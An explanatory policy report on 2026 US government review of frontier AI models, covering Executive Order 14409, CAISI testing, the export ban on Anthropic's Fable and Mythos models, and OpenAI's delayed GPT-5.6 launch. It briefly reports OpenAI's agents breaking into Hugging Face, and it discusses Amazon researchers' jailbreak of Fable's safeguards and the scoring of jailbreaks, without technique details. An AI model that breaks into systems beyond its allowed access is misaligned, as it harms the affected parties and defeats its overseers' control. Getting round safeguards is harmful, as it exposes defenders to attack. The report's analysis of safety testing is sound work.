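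On 2 December the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The offices said the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The same day the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and should also resist future quantum computers.

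Many readers assumed the warning concerned a paper Anthropic had published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. Mallory Knodel criticised the alarm over that paper in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026), pointing out that the outside cryptographers who reviewed it found no practical break of deployed standards. But a US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery "new" and "valid" but saw no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

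The claim that the NSA asked for a pause comes from press reports, first in The New York Times. HeadTopics adds that the agency wanted any further work limited to small teams that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had made much faster progress than expected. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused.

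OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention any such request in their joint statement of 5 December, which OpenAI published. They wrote that they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, had promptly reported them, and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also defended the testing, saying that "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act". The news agency AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took this to mean that the tests were continuing. The NSA did not immediately answer AFP's questions.

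Defenders need a much longer head start for a weakness in the mathematics of encryption than for a software flaw, because one patch can't fix it. Every system that uses the method has to switch to another. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedule. US agencies have until 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and switching methods won't protect data they have already copied.

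Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, accepts the case for careful disclosure but rejects slower research. She argues that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser, 2026). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The disagreement depends on how close other laboratories are. If they are years behind, secrecy in the US provides most of the time needed to replace vulnerable systems. If they are months behind, a pause gains little time and keeps defenders from learning which systems to replace first. Guarding the methods against theft makes sense in both cases.

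A rule that applied only at launch would have come too late to contain these discoveries, because the researchers made them with models the public did not have. The order provides for early access to models, so a request about what researchers may study goes beyond it. Officials are also interested in how companies supervise their own systems. On 3 December the White House met six companies that had signed its AI accord, and the companies agreed to hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year, CNA reported.

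### Economic stakes

Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs perhaps $500 billion a year worldwide, though it says the figure is uncertain. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the US agencies' December statement listed finance, communications, energy and healthcare among the critical sectors, and that the agencies expected criminals to gain access to advanced AI. One company's decision to launch a model can therefore impose costs on thousands of organisations that never bought it. Economists call such costs externalities, a standard reason for public oversight.

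However, many of the exposed organisations also depend on AI models. A bank may use a hosted model to write and check its software, and Anthropic's June shutdown cut off customers whether or not they posed any risk. Delay also creates a security risk, because a small hospital or software firm outside the early-access group can't use a new model to look for flaws in its own systems until the public gets it.

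The money at stake in a launch similarly strengthens the case for outside review and makes delay more harmful to the company. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in early September both companies were preparing stock-market listings of possibly record size, and had to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. A company in that position has a strong motive to judge its own model ready, which is a reason to have someone else check. But if a model leads the market for six months, a 30-day review uses up a sixth of its lead. A delay hurts a company most when it is unpredictable and applies only to that company. A fixed delay for every American developer would hurt less, since companies could plan for it and none would fall behind its domestic rivals.

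### China and the intelligence agencies

Washington also wants to preserve the American lead in AI. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it argued that the US and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead" and that governments should help assess the risks. Seeing a model early lets officials consider which foreign users should have it before any of them do. Concern about foreign access led to the export-control letter behind Anthropic's June shutdown.

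Distillation is a particular worry because it can begin as soon as a developer sells access to customers it can't vouch for. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models on an "industrial scale", according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. A reviewer could test before release whether the developer would notice someone harvesting outputs in bulk. Holding the model back would only postpone the copying, and it would give Chinese developers time to catch up on their own. A government that wants to protect the lead therefore has reason to review the developer's defences quickly and avoid a long delay.

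Intelligence agencies have their own reason to want a model first. A model that finds unknown flaws in every major operating system can help the NSA break into foreign computers as well as help Americans fix their own. Anthropic wrote in April that its talks with US officials covered the "offensive and defensive" abilities of Mythos. The two uses conflict, because a flaw stops being useful for spying once the software's maker fixes it, while the head-start argument requires makers to fix flaws quickly. Outsiders can't tell how the NSA balances them, because its reviews are secret.

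VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models thoroughly. He says its role is "like a secret regulatory regime" that has rejected or pulled back several models, though the article doesn't name them. If the account is right, it is hard to reconcile with the White House's position in July that companies need no permission.

### Why review might become standard anyway

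These interests suggest that early review will become routine whatever the law requires. Nobody can recall open weights after publication, developers have strong reasons to hurry, and officials expect to be blamed if a model they never examined causes a disaster. Officials who can get an early look will therefore ask for one, and each company that agrees makes it harder for the next to refuse.

Developers cannot recall open weights after release, but this concern applies least to the models that American officials review, because the leading US developers mostly sell hosted access, which they can restrict after launch. Some harm from hosted models is also permanent, since nobody can take back stolen medical records or a rival model trained on their outputs. That justifies some checking before launch, though a gradual release under close monitoring would catch part of the same harm.

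The evidence that developers rush releases is mixed. Anthropic withheld Mythos without any legal duty to do so, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at building complete attacks as a main reason. OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and at first limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. But developers decide for themselves how long to wait, and they can misjudge the danger. OpenAI conceded in August that it could have acted sooner to prevent a break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Commercial pressure also shortens the wait. By October Anthropic was offering its strongest models, with fewer blocks on hacking tasks, to any security professional who qualified for one of three access tiers.

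Blame is the weakest of the three premises, because officials can also be blamed when they do check. If the NSA examines a model that later helps to shut down a hospital, people will ask why the agency let it through. If the agency holds a model back and a Chinese rival takes the company's customers, the company and its investors will complain. Officials are therefore safest if they see every model without approving any, which fits the White House's insistence that companies decide when to release. Secrecy makes this easier, since the public can't blame an agency for passing a model it doesn't know the agency saw. But secrecy also weakens the fear of blame that was supposed to make officials check carefully.

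## How is the United States' voluntary review meant to work?

American officials get early access to new models in two ways. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has agreements with individual developers. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 added a separate process, which Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to design. The order and a NIST summary of the agreements are public. But the White House has withheld the framework the agencies wrote under the order, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people who saw it or heard about the briefings.

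### The CAISI agreements

Under the agreements of 5 May 2026, CAISI can test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release and keep assessing them afterwards. The centre also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

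Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none. If an ordinary version refuses to write an exploit, testers can't tell whether it lacks the skill or was only trained to refuse. The difference matters because anyone who jailbreaks the model or steals its weights can use whatever skill it has. Testing the version with reduced or no safeguards measures that skill, and testing the customer version shows how well the safeguards contain it.

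Sharing a model without safeguards is risky, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes on AI and national security.

NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". Its announcement does not mention a minimum testing period or a duty to wait for CAISI's findings before launch. On paper, developers provide access, receive advice, and still control the launch date.

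CAISI's position was unsteady that spring. Its director, Chris Fall, had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who was pushed out after four days, according to Axios. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had removed its web page about the three new agreements within a week of the announcement. In June, Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the White House was curbing the centre's role.

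### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of the order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build the new process. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI. That is odd, because the commerce secretary had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing. A developer with a CAISI agreement could reasonably wonder whether it now had to deal with the NSA as well.

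Section 3(a), on the benchmark, requires the NSA director to consult the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Department of War before setting the classified threshold. Commerce is not on the list. Read strictly, the clause lets the director set the threshold but doesn't specify who applies it to a particular model. This omission probably matters little, since whoever sets a secret threshold will also know best which models cross it.

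Under section 3(b)(i), a developer can ask for a ruling on whether a model under development is covered, but it doesn't have to, and the ruling has no deadline.

Under section 3(b)(ii), the developer of a covered model can give the government early access to it for up to 30 days. The framework must set terms for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The Congressional Research Service notes that participants may face probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results, and that attackers may target the federal systems that hold the answers.

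Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The public hasn't seen the terms that determine whether an agency that receives a model for testing may also use it in its work.

Under section 3(b)(iii), the developer and the government choose together which organisations, called trusted partners, get the model early. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models, and it creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Anthropic had picked its own partners for Project Glasswing in April, but under the order officials have a say. The clause has no procedure for settling disagreements, though if the scheme is truly voluntary,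 the developer's choice prevails.

Section 3(c) disclaims licensing and preclearance, which rules out one legal route to clearance, but the disclaimer applies only to section 3. Section 5(a) preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic that same month rested on export controls, so the disclaimer did not prevent it.

Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer therefore couldn't sue if officials kept asking for more time after the 30-day limit, so the limit holds only as far as the administration chooses to respect it.

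The order also doesn't say what happens if the review finds a model too risky. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, had reported on 20 May, citing unnamed sources, that the White House would put off that decision. Officials could advise or try to persuade the company to delay release, but they would need authority from outside the order to require it.

### Thirty days before what?

Under the order, the 30 days end on the day the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. The Congressional Research Service describes the period correctly, but many reports say it ends on the day the public gets the model, including Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) and WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

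Public release comes later still, and the order sets no limit on how much later. Suppose the developer of a model called Heron follows every step.

| Date | Step | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer asks whether Heron is covered | None |
| 11 March | Officials say yes, and government access begins | None for the answer |
| 10 April | Trusted partners get access | Government access lasts up to 30 days |
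| 25 May | Public release | None for the partner stage |

The ten days for the ruling and the 45 days with partners are invented. With these figures, the public gets Heron 75 days after official access begins and 85 days after the developer first asked, even though everyone kept to the 30-day limit. Someone relying on the common version would expect the launch on 10 April.

The partner stage can also be very short. If it lasted one day, Heron could go public on 11 April. But it may be long for a model with strong hacking skills. Anthropic, for example, limited Mythos to selected organisations from April until June, when it released a public version with more guardrails.

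Counting the 30 days from the partner stage gives the government access before defenders. A hospital or bank on the partner list has to wait for officials to finish, so a slow review leaves it less time to search its own systems. Counting this way also leaves two cases unclear. If a developer plans no partner stage, the 30 days should probably be read as running to public release. Officials may also need to test a model to decide whether it is covered, and the order does not settle whether that testing counts towards the 30 days.

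### How 90 days became 30

Companies and officials bargained mainly over the length of the review window. In May, unnamed sources told Hadas Gold of CNN that one version of the order gave the government 90 days, while some of the companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days (*Trump could sign AI executive order as soon as Thursday*).

Trump planned to sign the order on Thursday 21 May but called it off hours beforehand. "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump had spoken with David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI since the previous evening. The industry was divided, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had told officials they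 favoured the voluntary system.

Accounts differ on why Trump delayed signing the order. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites a Politico report that the most senior executives could not come to the ceremony. The other explanation is that Sacks had warned about de facto licensing. The leaked draft, which Gizmodo printed in full, already disclaimed licensing and preclearance in the same words that Trump later signed. The objection must therefore have been about what officials might do with the process afterwards, which a disclaimer can't settle.

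One industry source asked Axios why the Treasury should lead on software flaws, a job that CISA and NIST usually do. The source also asked whether giving the US government a model for up to 90 days would stop a developer from sharing it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests. The shorter window reduces that problem but doesn't remove it, because the UK's AI Security Institute would still get the model only after the American agencies if it counts as another trusted partner.

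Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump to sign the order and asked for more oversight of the most powerful models. According to unnamed officials cited by WIRED, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, revived the order with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. They met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks on the phone. Trump was persuaded that enough of the industry would accept 30 days. He approved the text that night and signed it the next day.

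The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) concluded that the two versions differed substantively only in the length of access. A side-by-side reading supports this. Most of the other differences are minor changes in wording, such as "Federal Government" for "U.S. Government", though the draft also counted its 90 days back from release to other trusted partners. The companies that objected got the window cut from 90 days to 30, still about twice as long as some had asked for, and the rest of the design stayed the same.

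### The framework nobody outside can read

*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that when the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished, an official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order makes only the benchmarking process classified, so the White House is choosing to withhold the rest, including the procedure for approaching the government and the terms protecting a company's model.

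The White House briefed companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended. The Daily Signal reported that Google attended too. Two days after the briefing, Fortune reported that those present had agreed to the arrangement.

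Reports conflict on how much the leading companies already knew. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. Semafor, citing people familiar with the plans, wrote on the day of the meeting that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both could be right if the companies had seen a draft but not the final text. In September, Axios' sources said that industry had sent back edits to a draft, but that the White House did not let attendees at the August meeting scan or photograph the finished document, so companies were working largely from memory.

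Axios also published the fullest account of the contents, in its 4 August report on the framework, which rests entirely on unnamed sources. It gives these main points:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks. The framework defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" clearly.
- Open models are exempt, and nothing in the framework restricts them once their developers have released them.
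- During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

If this account is accurate, the framework departs from the order in two ways. The order's category depends on cyber ability alone, while the framework's "national security risks" could also include biological weapons. And the framework exempts open models, which the order does not. This exemption removes the releases for which an early look matters most. It also suits Nvidia, whose chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, advocated open models and had met Trump the week before the briefing. The exemption may not last, as officials told companies at the briefing that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to The Daily Signal.

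The access limits are harder to interpret because the Axios report doesn't specify whose employees they cover. If they cover government staff, they would protect the company's secrets. They would be more intrusive if they cover the developer's own staff, because companies use new models internally before launch, and the review would interrupt that work as well as delay sales.

Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. Testing an early version can give misleading results, because later training may add abilities and the safeguards may be unfinished. But testing a nearly finished model leaves little time to fix problems, and the company has usually planned its launch by then, so a serious finding would put the government's advice in conflict with the schedule.

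As of September, Axios' sources still did not know how a company should approach the government or who would examine its model. One said the government's definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies that they would know when they were making one. The final text also had no process for companies to publicly report harm caused by an unreleased model, a gap that drew attention after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

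### Requests to publish

Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to the administration on 3 August, the day it announced that the framework was complete. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they objected to the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to restricting models. They asked for an unclassified account of the policy within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and for a framework set out in law.

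Chris McGuire, a China and technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling" and argued that the country could not regulate so important a technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House in early September to release the text. In October Gold reported that two Democratic senators wanted to know how far industry had influenced the framework. The question is fair, because the companies under review had edited a draft that Congress and the public never saw.

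Some secrecy may be justified, since published details of the storage and logging rules could help a thief. That reason doesn't apply to the steps for requesting a ruling or the categories of trusted partner. US allies also have an interest in those, and they don't know whether foreign governments can qualify as trusted partners. When Axios asked in August, the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not respond, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

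The White House does not appear to have published the framework by early December. Meanwhile, it has promoted a separate accord that six large companies signed in September. Developers that missed the August briefing still have to decide whether to submit a model without being able to read the terms.

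## What happened when the US government held models back in June 2026?

In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted access to leading AI models twice, before its agencies had finished the framework that Executive Order 14409 called for. The Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two models it had already released, and White House offices asked OpenAI to delay the public launch of GPT-5.6. Both companies complied. Because the first was an order after launch and the second a request before it, the two cases are different kinds of evidence about whether developers now need clearance.

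### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June to 1 July

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had filters that redirected requests about hacking or biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing.

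In the weeks before Fable's launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials about the launch several times and they did not object. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company went further and said the government had approved the release.

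Other officials were uneasy about who was using Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, but Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan (2026) relay this in *The week that changed AI* from The Washington Post, which also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. A source close to Anthropic told them the company had quickly cut off a telecoms firm when officials asked.

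The immediate trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call about another subject with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

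Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. David Sacks, who was advising the White House, wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Senior officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to work with them (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). An Anthropic source told Axios that the company was given 90 minutes, in a 1 p.m. call, to take both models down because of an unexplained "national security threat". In both sides' accounts, officials asked for a withdrawal before they ordered anything, and Anthropic did not agree.

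At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs an export licence for a named item. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, with criminal and civil penalties for not complying, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could get the models, Reuters reported, but Anthropic said he gave no specifics. Lawyers disagreed about whether he had the power to issue the order.

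American users lost access too, although the order did not cover them. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export, so the ban applied to non-citizens in American offices, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for ending it (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic engineers flew to Washington to negotiate.

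On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported, to more than 100 US companies and agencies. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, since they could vet a hundred American institutions but not the general public.

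Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, his letter listed Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

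Fable came back worldwide on 1 July with a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in over 99% of cases the filter blocks the technique Amazon found, but that it also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic was still working with officials to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Officials feared that people could use the jailbreak to access Mythos's hacking abilities through the public model. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market were not national security threats because none had passed the bar that Mythos set. On this view, a small gap in the safeguards matters because of the abilities they block, and a foreign intelligence service might have the time and skill to widen it.

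Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what Amazon had obtained with it. On 12 June it said that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few simple, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Its fuller account on 30 June added that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

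Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a lot of money at stake. Amazon declined to discuss its report, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read it at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. CAISI, part of the department that issued the order, provides stronger support. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's paraphrase of CAISI's view, but the company had good reason not to misrepresent an agency whose parent department could reimpose the ban.

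The comparisons show that the jailbreak added nothing new on the tasks in Amazon's report. Someone might still have pushed the technique further, and Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak. But if every model can be broken in some way, withdrawing models over any jailbreak would keep them all off the market. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials initially insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass. The officials settled for a filter against one technique and Anthropic's promises to cooperate.

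The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In the draft, a jailbreak scores higher if it goes far beyond what existing tools can do, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to use, and is easy to obtain. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion.

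### GPT-5.6, 24 June to 9 July

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Two White House offices, those of the national cyber director and the president's science and technology adviser, asked the company to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. A source said that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, and that the government stepped in because of its "Mythos-like" capability.

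OpenAI's own safety rules did not require that much caution. In its tests the flagship version, Sol, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks for an exploit, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below its "critical" level for cyber risk, though it still planned stronger safeguards and a phased release. The agencies had not finished their classified threshold, so OpenAI couldn't have predicted from any government rule that officials would want the model held back.

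About 20 organisations got the GPT-5.6 preview at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI proposed the names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Altman announced the change on X as "bad news". He wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*. His objection has some force, because officials who choose the first customers can give some firms an advantage over their competitors, which testing alone doesn't do.

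CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). That report, published on 8 July, described a "green light", the phrase the White House rejected. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days later than planned.

That day Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials, but did not say what they were. Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that he approved of government testing as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next round to go more smoothly. It is unclear from his account whether officials made the changes a condition of launch, which would make the process clearance in substance, or whether OpenAI simply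 accepted good advice, in which case the limited preview was its only concession.

### The argument that this is licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argued in August that the administration's steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step had created one. He says the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. His argument rests largely on the sequence of events. Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement on 2 June. Ten days later his commerce secretary forced two Anthropic models off the market, and two weeks after that OpenAI accepted a restriction it openly disliked. Conner thinks the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, so officials could get what they wanted from OpenAI by asking.

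Some of the administration's statements support Conner. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In June an official told Axios that anything at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. These statements are hard to reconcile with the White House's insistence in July that companies need no permission.

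The programme is voluntary on paper, but OpenAI's explanation of its limited preview suggests it expected that refusing one would slow the launch. Executive Order 14409 gives officials no power to block a release, and OpenAI presented the preview as its own choice. But it also called the preview the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Fear of being treated like Anthropic can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had been working with officials on the launch since before Anthropic withdrew its models, according to Axios' source.

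Anthropic is the only company known to have refused a request in June, and it faced an export ban the same day. But its refusal concerned a model already on the market. The government might respond quite differently to a developer that declined to submit a model for testing, and neither June case shows whether it would.

The controls were also brief and aimed at one company, whereas a licensing law would cover every developer above some threshold. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass stressed that the department needed only two weeks to address its concerns before it cleared Mythos for the first institutions. That limited the direct harm, but the effects have lasted longer than the ban. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose it and, as Spencer Fane notes, set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Anthropic also promised government testers early access to any model that materially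 advances abilities relevant to national security. Other developers made no such promises in June, but they saw what had happened, and one person told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House."

The strongest objection to Conner's argument is that earlier testing had not protected Anthropic. Government testers worked on Fable for weeks without officials objecting to the launch, yet officials forced it off the market three days after release. A licence normally gives its holder some security, because a regulator needs grounds to revoke it. Anthropic instead faced something like a power of recall, which officials could use whatever the testers had found. For a developer this may be worse than licensing, because passing the tests doesn't ensure that a model can stay on the market. Fable's removal may also explain why Lutnick wanted every relevant agency to approve GPT-5.6 before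 launch, since part of the government had helped to test Fable while the NSA was reportedly seeking controls on Anthropic's models.

Conner's description therefore fits GPT-5.6 better than the initial release of Fable. OpenAI delayed its launch while it held talks with officials. Anthropic released Fable on its own schedule and needed the government's agreement only to make it available again.

Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to a president exercising this power in secret, without public rules or court review. Anthropic took a similar position on 12 June, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

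### Was the order political?

Anthropic had been in open conflict with the administration since the winter. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", and the company wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). No US business had received that label before, according to Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Sacks had also publicly attacked the company, calling it "woke" and accusing it of using fear to shape regulation in its favour.

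Given this history, many people suspected retaliation. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, wrote at first that he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. He later called the company "a political enemy of this Administration", partly by its own choice, in a passage quoted by techyes. Officials also seemed irritated. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the ban would never have happened if the company had moved to fix or pause the model. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* took the Axios reporting to mean that Anthropic's relationship with the government may have mattered more than the security risk.

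Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, and several facts support him. The warning came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little to gain from hurting it. The NSA's reported concern about foreign access predated Fable. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos, though Anthropic said they never raised this with it. Anthropic had also spent two months describing the Mythos models as too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus, whom Kahn quotes, wrote that a company that calls its product "a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it eventually.

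The strongest evidence against a purely political motive is that officials held back OpenAI two weeks later, even though Altman had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit on 17 June. But OpenAI negotiated a list of customers before launch, while Anthropic got 90 minutes' notice, by its account, and then a worldwide ban. Timing explains some of this difference, because Fable was already in public use and officials believed people could misuse it immediately.

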